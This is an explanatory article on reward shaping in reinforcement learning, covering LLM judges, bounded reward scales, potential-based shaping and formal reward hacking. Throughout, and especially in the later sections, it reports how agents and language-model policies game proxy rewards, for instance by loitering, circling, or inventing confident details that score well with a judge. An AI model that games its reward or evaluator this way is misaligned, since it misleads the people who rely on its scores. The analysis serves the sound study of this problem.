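# Reward shaping with language-model feedback: misspecified rewards and bounded reward scales

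## Rewards, reward shaping and how a language model supplies them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program returns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Many engineers still write the reward rule by hand, but a large language model can now supply the reward, either by judging what the system did or by writing the rule itself. Reward shaping means adding to the reward or transforming it to make learning faster or more stable. Designers often also keep the reward within a fixed range, such as minus one to one. This bounded scale prevents some training failures but not others.

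### A key, a door and a goal

In *Door Key*, a small practice task from the Farama Foundation, an agent (the system in training) must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green goal square. It can turn left or right, step forward, pick up an object, or toggle the door. At each step it receives a description of a seven-by-seven patch of squares and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, now usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

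Success earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), and failure earns 0. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) illustrates this with two paths through an eight-by-eight grid with a limit of 640 steps. The direct path takes 18 steps and earns 0.9747. A detour of 28 steps earns 0.9606.

What the learning algorithm tries to increase is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, by a factor gamma (γ) per step:

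G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, the discounted return from the starting square is about 0.82 for the direct path and about 0.73 for the detour. Discounting therefore adds considerably to the reward formula's slight preference for finishing sooner.

This task is hard because nearly every step earns zero reward. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the agent gets nothing for picking up the key or unlocking the door. The only reward comes at the end, so it is called a sparse reward. A policy that starts out moving at random has to find the key, pick it up, open the door and walk to the goal, all by luck, before the algorithm has anything to learn from. In a large grid, that may never happen within a practical amount of training.

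Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate steps. A hand-written version in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) gives a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal. It also gives 0.01 for each step towards the current target and penalizes each step away from it, so an agent gains nothing by pacing back and forth. With these rewards, an agent that picks up the key by chance learns something even if it gets no further.

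When designers shape a reward, they start to specify how to do the task as well as what to achieve, and they may get the "how" wrong. One family of added rewards, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but flat bonuses for milestones don't have that guarantee.

### When the reward and the aim come apart

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy reward is the number that training uses in its place. A mismatch between the two is called reward misspecification. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward through behaviour that fails or harms the true objective.

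Suppose a designer decides that carrying the key is a good sign and gives the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step on which it holds the key. The agent can then collect reward by picking up the key and standing still until time runs out. The reward is misspecified as soon as the designer writes the rule, but reward hacking begins only when a policy learns to exploit it. A weak learner may never do so, which is one reason a flawed reward can look fine for a long time.

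The best-known real case of a misspecified reward is the boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent learned to play CoastRunners, a game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

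People often cite the boat as a failure of reward shaping. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. That is a fair description of their effect, but the points were the game's own scoring system, which OpenAI adopted as its reward, not a bonus added to help the agent learn. An existing score can be as poor a proxy as an added bonus.

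### Three routes from a language model to a reward

*The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024) distinguishes between using a language model's output as the entire proxy reward and using it as a shaping term added to the task's existing reward. In either case, there are three different ways to produce the numerical value.

**Scoring behaviour directly.** In *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a user states an objective once, before training, through a few examples or a short description. This suits aims such as "versatile" negotiation, which people recognise but find hard to write as a formula. During training, a program assembles a prompt from a description of the task, the user's objective, an account of what happened in the episode, and a question asking whether the behaviour met the objective. A small parser converts the language model's text answer into a reward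 of 0 or 1 for the learner. For their simplest games, Kwon and colleagues reduced the number of queries by asking about outcomes in batches and storing the answers.

A language model that supplies rewards in this way is called an LLM judge. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of reinforcement learning for language models by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), notes that such a judge can give a rating as well as a yes or no. If the prompt asks for a whole number from 1 to 10, one line of code can map the answer onto the range from minus one to one, so that a 7 becomes about 0.33. The designer can also use the probabilities that the model gives to each possible score. If it gives 60 percent to 7 and 40 percent to 8, the expected score is 7.4, which is a finer signal than either whole number. The prompt and the parser fix the range in all these versions, so bounding the reward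 takalmost no extra work. However, the judge can assess only the behaviour described in the text it receives. In the key-and-door task, it cannot lower the score for detours that the written account leaves out.

**Comparing pairs.** Here the language model does its work before the policy trains. It reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, over and over, until there is a large collection of choices. A separate network, the reward model, then learns to assign each answer a single score that agrees with those choices. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, describes this procedure as reinforcement learning from AI feedback; in the older version, from human feedback, people make the choices. The usual training rule for the reward model is the Bradley-Terry loss, which treats the chance that answer A beats answer B as

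P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A gap of 2 points corresponds to a preference of about 88 percent. During the policy's own training the language model is out of the loop, and the learner receives the reward model's score.

The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit the choices equally well. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and they also have no natural ceiling. A designer who wants a bounded scale has to impose it afterwards, for instance by clipping (replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit) or by passing the score through an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. Both methods cause saturation, which means that near the upper limit, a better answer gets almost no additional reward.

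**Writing the reward as code.** *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write reward functions for several tasks, including the key-and-door task. The model reads a description of the task and of the information available at each step, such as the agent's position and what it is carrying, and returns a Python function. The function then computes the reward at every step, with no further need for the language model. It also has a small memory that lasts for one episode, so it can reward the agent for getting the key only once. The generated code first runs in a restricted environment, and if it crashes, the language model gets the error message and up to three more tries.

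In the one-shot version, the language model gets no feedback on how its reward function performed. Wang and colleagues also built a version with feedback, in which a policy trains for a short trial of 500 episodes and a program checks the outcome. If the average shaped reward exceeds 0.5 while fewer than a fifth of the episodes succeed, the program warns the language model that the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. The model then revises its function, for up to three rounds. Wang and colleagues call this check a rule of thumb, not proof of reward hacking. The learner receives whatever number the code returns, which is bounded only if the prompt specified a bound or the model included one anyway.

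### How the number changes the policy

All the methods relevant here build on the policy gradient. The policy runs an episode, and the algorithm then raises or lowers the probability of each action taken, in proportion to the difference between the return and a baseline. If the baseline is 0.8, a return of 0.9 makes the episode's actions a little more likely, and a return of 0.7 makes them a little less likely. The difference between a return and the expected return is called the advantage. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action does not change the average direction of learning, and it reduces noise when the baseline is a good estimate of the expected return. Without a baseline, both episodes would have made their actions more likely, and it would have taken many repetitions to find out which was better.

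Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Wang and colleagues used throughout, gets its baseline from a second network, the critic, which predicts the return from the current situation. The critic should predict a higher return for an agent that already holds the key, so that agent's baseline is higher. PPO also limits each update by comparing an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one. In Wang and colleagues' settings, the update gains nothing from raising this ratio above 1.2 for an action that did better than the baseline, or from lowering it below 0.8 for one that did worse. This is also called clipping, but it limits how fast the policy changes and does not limit the reward.

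Yang and colleagues set out how the same vocabulary applies when the policy is itself a language model. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an episode is one complete answer. Usually a single reward arrives at the end, and γ is 1. Because a language model can easily answer the same prompt many times, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers and uses their mean reward as the baseline, so it needs no critic. It usually also divides each reward's difference from the mean by the group's standard deviation. For four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is about 0.14, and the group-relative advantages are roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

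Training a language model this way often includes a KL penalty, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Its purpose is to keep the policy near a reference policy, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. In a common form, the learner receives

reward − β × log(π(answer) ÷ π_ref(answer)),

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current and the reference policy give to the answer, and the coefficient β sets the price of drifting. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become twenty times as likely as it was costs about 0.3. That is a serious deduction on a scale from minus one to one, and a trivial one if rewards run into the dozens. A value of β therefore means little until one knows the scale of the reward.

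### Bounding a reward and bounding a return

Keeping every reward between −1 and 1 limits the reward at each step, but the learner maximizes the return, which adds up the rewards from all steps. Without discounting, the return over 640 steps could lie anywhere between −640 and 640. With a discount factor γ below 1, its absolute value cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − γ), however long the episode. For γ = 0.99, this limit is 100.

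The bonus for carrying the key shows that an agent can gain by stalling even when every reward is small. When the bonus is added to the task's own reward, an agent that picks up the key on its sixth step and reaches the goal on step 18 gets a discounted return of about 1.05. If it picks up the key and then stands still until the step limit, its return is about 1.90. No single reward in either episode exceeds one, so clipping rewards at one would change nothing, and standing still would still give the higher return. The boat in the lagoon was a similar case, because it got modest points per target but could keep circling. Capping the points for each target would not have removed the incentive to circle.

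A designer can bound the return, which is the sum of the rewards, by rewarding each milestone only once. With 0.2 for the key, 0.4 for the door and 1 for the goal, the return is at most 1.6, excluding the small rewards for distance. The memory in Wang and colleagues' reward functions makes one-time rewards possible, though the researchers point out that even a one-time bonus can change which course of action has the highest return.

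When the learner receives only one score per episode, the bound on the reward is also the bound on the return. This applies to Kwon and colleagues' yes-or-no verdict on an episode and to a single score for a language model's complete answer. If a designer asked the same judge to score every step of the key-and-door task, on the same scale from minus one to one, the undiscounted return could again reach 640.

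## How shifting, stretching and capping a reward change what is best

The best policy for a given reward is the one with the highest expected return, meaning the return averaged over all chance outcomes. Moving a judge's ratings onto a new scale can change which policy is best. Suppose a judge rates every step from 0 to 1 and the designer wants a scale from -1 to 1. The usual conversion doubles each rating and subtracts 1, so 0.6 becomes 0.2. This both stretches and shifts the ratings, and the two changes have very different effects.

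### Stretching all of the reward, or part of it

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number. If one policy has an expected return of 3 and another has 2, doubling the rewards makes these 6 and 4, and the first policy is still better. The best policy therefore stays the same, although the size of the learning updates may change.

Often, though, the language model supplies only one part of the reward. Suppose a quick route through the key-and-door grid earns 0.97 from the task and 0.20 in total from the judge, while a more careful route earns 0.90 and 0.25. The quick route has the higher total, 1.17 to 1.15. If the designer doubles only the judge's ratings, the careful route has the higher total, 1.40 to 1.37. The judge's original ratings haven't changed, but they now have twice as much weight relative to the task reward.

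Stretching a reward also weakens a KL penalty relative to that reward. When a policy writes one answer and gets one score, the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times e^(reward ÷ β). With β = 0.1, a rating gap of 0.4 between two answers multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by e⁴, or about 55. On a scale twice as wide, the gap is 0.8 and the multiplier is e⁸, or nearly 3,000. Doubling the rewards is therefore equivalent to halving β, so a designer who moves from a 0-to-1 scale to a scale from −1 to 1 has to double β to keep the old balance. That move also subtracts 1 from every doubled reward, which has no effect here because every answer gets exactly one score. In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the stretch, so the KL penalty's weight does not depend on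 the rating scale if the penalty is a separate term outside that division.

### Shifting the reward when episodes differ in length

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c × T to the undiscounted return of an episode with T steps. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If the agent can influence the length, the constant gives it an incentive to prolong the episode when c is positive and to end it sooner when c is negative.

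Suppose a judge rates every step 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale, whatever the agent does, and finishing the task adds a reward of 1. Without discounting, an agent that finishes in 10 steps receives 10 × 0.6 + 1 = 7, while one that loiters until the 50-step limit receives 30. An agent that fails on its first step, such as by walking into lava, ends the episode with 0.6.

| Scale and typical rating | Reward per step | Finish in 10 steps | Loiter for 50 steps | Fail at step 1 |
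|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, judge gives 0.6 | 0.6 | 7 | **30** | 0.6 |
| −1 to 1, judge gives 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | **10** | 0.2 |
| −1 to 0, judge gives 0.6 | −0.4 | −3 | −20 | **−0.4** |
| −1 to 1, judge gives 0.4 | −0.2 | −1 | −10 | **−0.2** |

Typical ratings refer to the original 0-to-1 scale, and bold marks the best outcome for the agent. Changing to a −1-to-1 scale reduces the advantage of loitering from 23 to 7 but does not remove it. On the −1-to-0 scale, loitering becomes the worst choice, but failing immediately is better than finishing. A slightly harsher judge has the same effect on the −1-to-1 scale.

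Finishing is not the best choice in any of the four rows. It is best only if the reward per step, r, satisfies both 10r + 1 > 50r and 10r + 1 > r, which puts r between about −0.11 and 0.025. On the scale from minus one to one, the judge's typical rating would have to be between about 0.44 and 0.51. A new prompt or a different language model could easily move the rating out of that range.

A judge that distinguished progress from idling would make this much easier. If it gave 0.2 to steps that made progress and −0.2 to idle ones, finishing would earn 3, loitering would earn −10, and immediate failure would earn 0.2 at most. The important condition is therefore that zero falls between the ratings for progress and the ratings for idling, which a symmetric range does not guarantee.

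In the second row of the table, loitering still earns more than finishing when rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.99, finishing earns about 2.8 and loitering about 7.9. A cap of 1 per step still allows a discounted return of 100, and an agent that earns 1 at every step collects about 63 of that in its first 100 steps. If the episode has no time limit, finishing at once for a reward of 1 is better than loitering forever only if each idle step gives a reward of less than 0.01. The designer could instead raise the reward for finishing, but in the second row it would have to exceed 8, which is impossible if every reward is capped at 1.

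### The same effect in imitation learning

Researchers in imitation learning had already run into this problem with a different automatic judge. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's actions from the learner's. Its output D is the estimated probability that an action came from the expert, and a formula turns D into a reward at every step. Two common formulas are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative.

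Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, worked through an example with three states, in which the expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Under the positive formula, a fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for the expert's first move, 0.48 for the second, and close to zero for a step back. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of about 0.77, while stepping back once and repeating the first move before finishing gives about 1.06. The direct route would be better only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2 percent of the reward for the last.

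Experiments by Kostrikov and colleagues showed that the sign of the reward alone can affect what a robot learns. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, they fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the robot received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright prolonged the episode. On simulated robot-arm tasks that required speed, the positive formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

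A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out that it starts out mostly negative, because the discriminator easily recognizes an untrained policy, so agents often learn to end the episode early. The harsh judge in the last row of the table creates the same incentive.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, called the two problems survival bias and termination bias. They tested the formulas on five small grid tasks, including Door Key:

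| Reward formula | Door Key | Go To Door | Red Blue Doors | Dist Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Positive or negative | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

In Door Key, only reaching the goal ends the episode early, so an agent that gains from stopping early has to solve the task. The other three tasks in the table can also end early through a mistake, such as opening the wrong door or touching lava. When Jena and colleagues gave agents a constant negative reward in Go To Door, the agents went to the nearest door. The success rates come from three training runs per method, with 20 recorded attempts each. That is weak evidence for the smaller differences between the last two rows, but the complete failure of the positive formula is unlikely to be due to chance.

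Jena and colleagues also showed why capping the positive reward, which implementations usually do to keep training stable, does not help. In their analysis, an ideal discriminator gives a fixed reward for each expert action and zero otherwise, and looping still beats finishing whenever γ is at least 0.618. Their argument for a reward that can be positive or negative assumes that every action the expert would not take earns a negative reward. An LLM judge that scores from minus one to one therefore protects against looping only if it rates idle steps below zero.

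Most algorithms treat everything after the end of an episode as worth zero, which makes ending attractive when rewards are negative and unattractive when they are positive. Kostrikov and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which is to learn a reward for the absorbing state, an imaginary state that the agent enters at the end and never leaves. Jena and colleagues' own version of this method solved Door Key in 83 percent of attempts but Go To Door in only 26 percent. They attributed the poor result to the method's failure to distinguish a successful ending from other endings.

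### Paying for improvement

The loitering agent earns its reward because the judge pays for how good a situation is. A designer can pay for the change instead. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts these two uses of the same rating, which researchers usually write as Φ and call a potential. With direct shaping, the agent receives Φ at each step. With potential-based shaping, it receives

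F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state),

on top of the task's own reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged.

The proof takes a few lines. Let the agent pass through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

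Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses, or telescopes, to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true if the episode never ends and γ is below 1, because γ^T then shrinks towards zero. The agent's choices cannot affect where it started, so all policies gain or lose the same amount from that starting state, and the best policy is still the best. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, notes that a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal for the same reason.

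Klassen illustrates the difference with a bicycle. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, without limit. With a potential that rises by 3 per square, the move back also loses 3, so going forward and back totals −2, as it did without shaping. The problem occurred in an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), which Klassen quotes. Their simulated bicycle received rewards for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

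In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of change, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some task unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes all the changes that are safe for a given task.

Let Φ be a language model's rating of the current situation, from minus one to one, with γ = 0.99. If the rating itself were the reward, an agent that stands still in a situation rated 0.8 would get 0.8 per step. Under potential-based shaping it gets 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008. Moving from a situation rated −0.5 to one rated 0.3 gives a reward of about 0.80, and moving back gives about −0.80. A single shaping reward can reach 1.99, which is outside the range of the ratings. But over a whole episode the discounted shaping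 rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which lies between −1 and 1, whereas the discounted sum of the ratings themselves could reach 100.

With potential-based shaping, the judge's mistakes don't change which policy is best. If the judge overrates a useless situation, the agent gains reward on entering it and loses that reward on leaving. But the judge also can't add a new aim. If a user wants a versatile negotiator and the task reward counts only closed deals, the shaping will not make versatility part of the objective. It also would not have fixed the boat race, where the game's own score was the problem.

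The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learner on a 25-by-25 grid with an ideal potential, equal to the best achievable return from each square. The learner converged quickly when its starting estimate for every action was zero, but with starting estimates of −1 or 1 it had not converged after 100,000 steps.

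The range of the ratings matters in this early phase. For a task that gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with starting estimates of zero, Müller and Kudenko derive that potentials should lie between 0 and 1. A rating of −0.8 breaks this condition. Because the potential at the end must be zero, an agent that fails from a situation rated −0.8 receives 0.8 on its last step, and with little experience it may learn from this as if it had succeeded. Converting the judge's ratings to a 0-to-1 scale before using them as a potential avoids this. Müller and Kudenko also show that, when Φ is positive, very small improvements receive a slightly negative reward. At a rating of 0.8, the improvement has to exceed about 0.008 for the reward to be positive. Whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 are much further apart than that, but expected scores can differ by less.

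### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem holds only if the learner still receives the task's own reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes rewards added to a task reward from rewards that replace it, and restricts the guarantee to added rewards. If the change in the judge's rating were the only reward, and the final potential were zero, every policy would have the same return, leaving the learner nothing to learn. The theorem does not apply when a judge's verdict is the entire reward, as in the experiments by Kwon and colleagues.

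Designers can most easily break the guarantee at the end of an episode. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that the original result covers endless tasks and tasks with a single absorbing state. However, training programs often cut episodes off at a step limit. Suppose the agent waits in a situation rated 0.8 until time runs out, and the program leaves that rating in place. Without discounting, the agent keeps the full 0.8. Trying to reach the goal earns 1 with a 70 percent chance and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 0.7 on average. Waiting therefore scores higher, even though it earns nothing from the task. To prevent this, the program has to set the potential to zero at the time limit as well as at the goal, which subtracts the 0.8 on the last step.

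*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that this correction, setting the final potential to zero, gives all episodes that miss the goal the same return, however close the agent came. The paper's method keeps non-zero potentials at the end, which is meant to speed up learning but no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

The treatment of endings also explains why a constant bonus is dangerous in tasks that end. Müller and Kudenko show that adding c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with the same potential, c ÷ (γ − 1), in every state. For c = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, that potential is −20. In an endless task, the bonus is therefore harmless. In a task that ends, the equivalence would require the potential to rise from −20 to zero on the last step, which would give the agent a final shaping reward of 20. An ordinary constant bonus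 pays only 0.2 on the last step and nothing afterwards, so the agent collects more bonus the longer it delays the end.

Other conditions concern how a program computes the difference in ratings:

- **The discount must match.** If the learner discounts by γ but the program pays Φ(next) − Φ(current), each step leaves an extra (1 − γ)Φ(next). At γ = 0.99, an agent that waits in a situation rated 0.8 earns 0.8 from its first rise to that rating and has no discounting cost to pay for staying there.
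- **The same rating must appear twice.** A program that asks the judge about a situation on arrival and again on departure may get 0.6 and then 0.4, which do not cancel. Random differences only add noise if they average out, but a systematic difference adds a real reward. Storing the first answer solves the problem. If the designer revises the judge during training, Bahrpeyma gives the safe form as γ times the new rating of the next state minus the old rating of the current one.
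- **The rating must not depend on the next action.** A judge may read the whole transcript so far, since *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials based on the history of states. If the judge rates the proposed action as well, the learner has to add that potential back when it chooses actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how a method for converting arbitrary bonuses into this form turned out to change the best policy after all. Behboudian and colleagues, who found the error in 2022, proposed reducing the bonuses to zero by the end of training instead.

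Reward code written by a language model generally meets none of these conditions unless a designer enforces them. Wang and colleagues state that their generated functions lack this guarantee because the functions omit the discount correction and may include extra terms, such as penalties for standing still.

### Capping the reward

Unlike stretching, clipping changes some rewards and leaves others alone, so it can change which action is best. Suppose one action yields 3 or 0 with equal probability, and another always yields 1. The first is better because it averages 1.5. If a program clips rewards at 1, the first action averages only 0.5 and the second still yields 1, so the second now looks better. Dividing every reward by 3 would also keep rewards within the limit, and the first action would stay ahead, with an average of 0.5 against about 0.33. But the designer would have to know the largest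 possible reward in advance.

A smooth S-shaped curve can cause the same reversal. The hyperbolic tangent, a common choice, turns 3 into about 0.995 and 1 into about 0.76, so the gamble's expected value falls to about 0.50, below the 0.76 for the certain reward. The reversal can also happen without chance. One reward of 3 is better than two rewards of 1, but after clipping at 1 the single reward is worth 1 while the two together are still worth 2.

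Clipping rewards at a lower limit makes all losses beyond that limit count the same. An action that gains 1 seven times out of ten and loses 10 otherwise is worth −2.3 on average, so doing nothing, which is worth 0, is better. With rewards clipped at −1, the same action is worth 0.4 and seems better than doing nothing. A designer who clips rewards to stabilize training can therefore produce a policy that avoids disasters no more than minor errors.

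A rating scale can cap the reward even when the code doesn't clip it. If a judge gives its top rating to both adequate and outstanding answers, a policy that always writes adequate answers will get a higher average rating than one that usually writes outstanding answers but occasionally writes a poor one, even if users would prefer the second policy.

Clipping can also break potential-based shaping, because the sum telescopes only if every rise and fall counts in full. Suppose an agent cycles through three situations rated −0.9, 0 and 0.9. Without discounting, it earns 0.9 for each of the two rises and loses 1.8 when it returns to the start, so the total is zero. If the program clips each shaping reward to between −1 and 1, the agent loses only 1 on the return and gains 0.8 per lap. It can then collect reward by going in circles, as the bicycle did.

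## Why a bounded reward can still be exploited

A correct conversion of a judge's ratings gives each answer a single score between −1 and 1 and keeps the same answers ranked highest. If the judge ranks the wrong answers highest, training on these scores still teaches the policy to write them.

### Two rankings of the same policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this risk a formal definition. They call a true reward and a proxy reward hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

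J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′),

where J is the expected return. Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Here are three invented policies for answering tax questions:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the facts and admits doubt | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Answers from memory | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Invents confident details | −0.7 | 0.9 |

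The proxy and true returns all lie between −1 and 1, but they rank the policies in opposite orders. Training that raises the proxy return therefore favors policies lower in the table, and the true return falls by 1.5. Clipping to −1 and 1 changes nothing because every value is already within that range.

Skalse and colleagues proved that such reversals are almost unavoidable across the set of all stochastic policies. These policies choose actions with certain probabilities, as a language model does when it samples words. On this set, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem covers environments with finitely many situations and actions, where rewards already have a minimum and a maximum, so bounding them does not prevent hacking.

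A bounded reward can be exploited even when it loses only a little detail. Suppose an excellent answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.2 and a useless one 0, but the judge gives 1 to the excellent answer and 0 to the other two. The judge never ranks a worse answer above a better one. A policy that always writes mediocre answers has a true return of 0.2 and a proxy return of 0. A policy that writes an excellent answer 10 percent of the time and a useless one otherwise has a true return and a proxy return of 0.1. The second policy therefore has a higher proxy return even though its true return is lower.

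*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives another proof of the theorem. At any policy, the proxy return and the true return each have a direction of steepest increase. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If they coincide everywhere, the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

The theorem still holds if we consider only policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. The exception is a finite list of policies, such as all the fully deterministic ones. Skalse and colleagues showed that for such a list there is always a proxy that differs from the true ranking without reversing any part of it. The judge in the example is safe in this sense if the policy must always write the same kind of answer, because the judge's only error is then a tie. *Imperfect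 World Models are Exploitable* slightly corrects this result by requiring that the policies differ from one another in more than one respect. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy that tells them apart must either agree with the true ranking or reverse it.

When the list of policies is finite, a safe proxy always exists, but the designer still has to find it. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean or skip each of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true ranking, but rewarding it for cleaning only the attic does, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better.

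Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It calls a pair of rewards hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny and training would never reach either policy. It also counts harmless disagreements, such as when a dishwashing robot could earn a low proxy reward by solving climate change. The theorem therefore makes it nearly certain that a judge's scores are hackable, but whether a policy trained on them will hack them depends on which errors the judge makes and whether the policy finds them during training.

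### What a language model's score leaves out

An LLM judge scores a description of an outcome, and two different outcomes can have the same description. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. If the robot stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes appear to be watered, and the proxy reward counts them as watered. That reward is hand-written, but an LLM judge would make the same mistake if it read a report that every plant looks wet. Changing the reward scale can't fix this, because the judge receives the same text whether or not the plants were watered.

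The judge also has to reduce many qualities to one number. Suppose it averages accuracy and clarity, each rated from 0 to 1. An answer with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity gets 0.7, and so does an answer with the two ratings swapped. Reporting the score to more decimal places would not distinguish them. If clarity is easier to improve, training will mostly improve clarity, even when users care more about accuracy.

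Instructions leave gaps as well. A request to reward "versatile" negotiation doesn't specify whether the negotiator has to change its offers or only its wording, so the judge relies on associations from its own training. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy trained on AI feedback is optimized toward another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots and verbal habits. For example, if the judge tends to score longer answers higher, the policy can learn to write longer answers. Purely random errors would give the policy much less to learn from, because they average out over many answers.

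*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that searched for better prompts instead of training a policy. One revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

### The proxy compression hypothesis

In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues try to explain such cases with what they call the proxy compression hypothesis. The true objective depends on many features of an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator compresses these features into a single score, so very different answers can get the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument might both get full marks. Since the fabricated argument is usually easier to produce, training pushes the policy towards it,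 which they call optimization amplification. They also describe co-adaptation, in which developers revise the evaluator, the policy adjusts to the revision, and the evaluator and policy end up sharing blind spots.

Much of this is argument. A score clearly contains less information than the answer it describes, but compression alone does not produce reward hacking. Wahi notes that one number can be enough to rank all answers correctly. The survey sometimes calls reward hacking inevitable, but that would also require assuming that the score omits or misjudges something important and that the policy can find answers that exploit the mistake.

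Amplification has the best experimental support. Wahi cites experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) in which optimization kept raising a reward model's score while an independent measure of quality declined. Co-adaptation is harder to assess. It cannot occur while the judge and its prompt stay fixed, although the policy can still adapt to the judge. The survey fits many published cases into its framework, which shows that the framework can describe them but not that compression caused them. A direct test would keep the policy and training method the same, vary how much detail the score preserves, and measure the resulting hacking.

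If the hypothesis is right, a bounded scale does little about the cause of exploitation. It may even add some compression at the top, where saturation gives good and excellent answers similar scores. But removing the bound would not restore information already lost in the description or in the reduction to a single number.

### A failure that a bound removes

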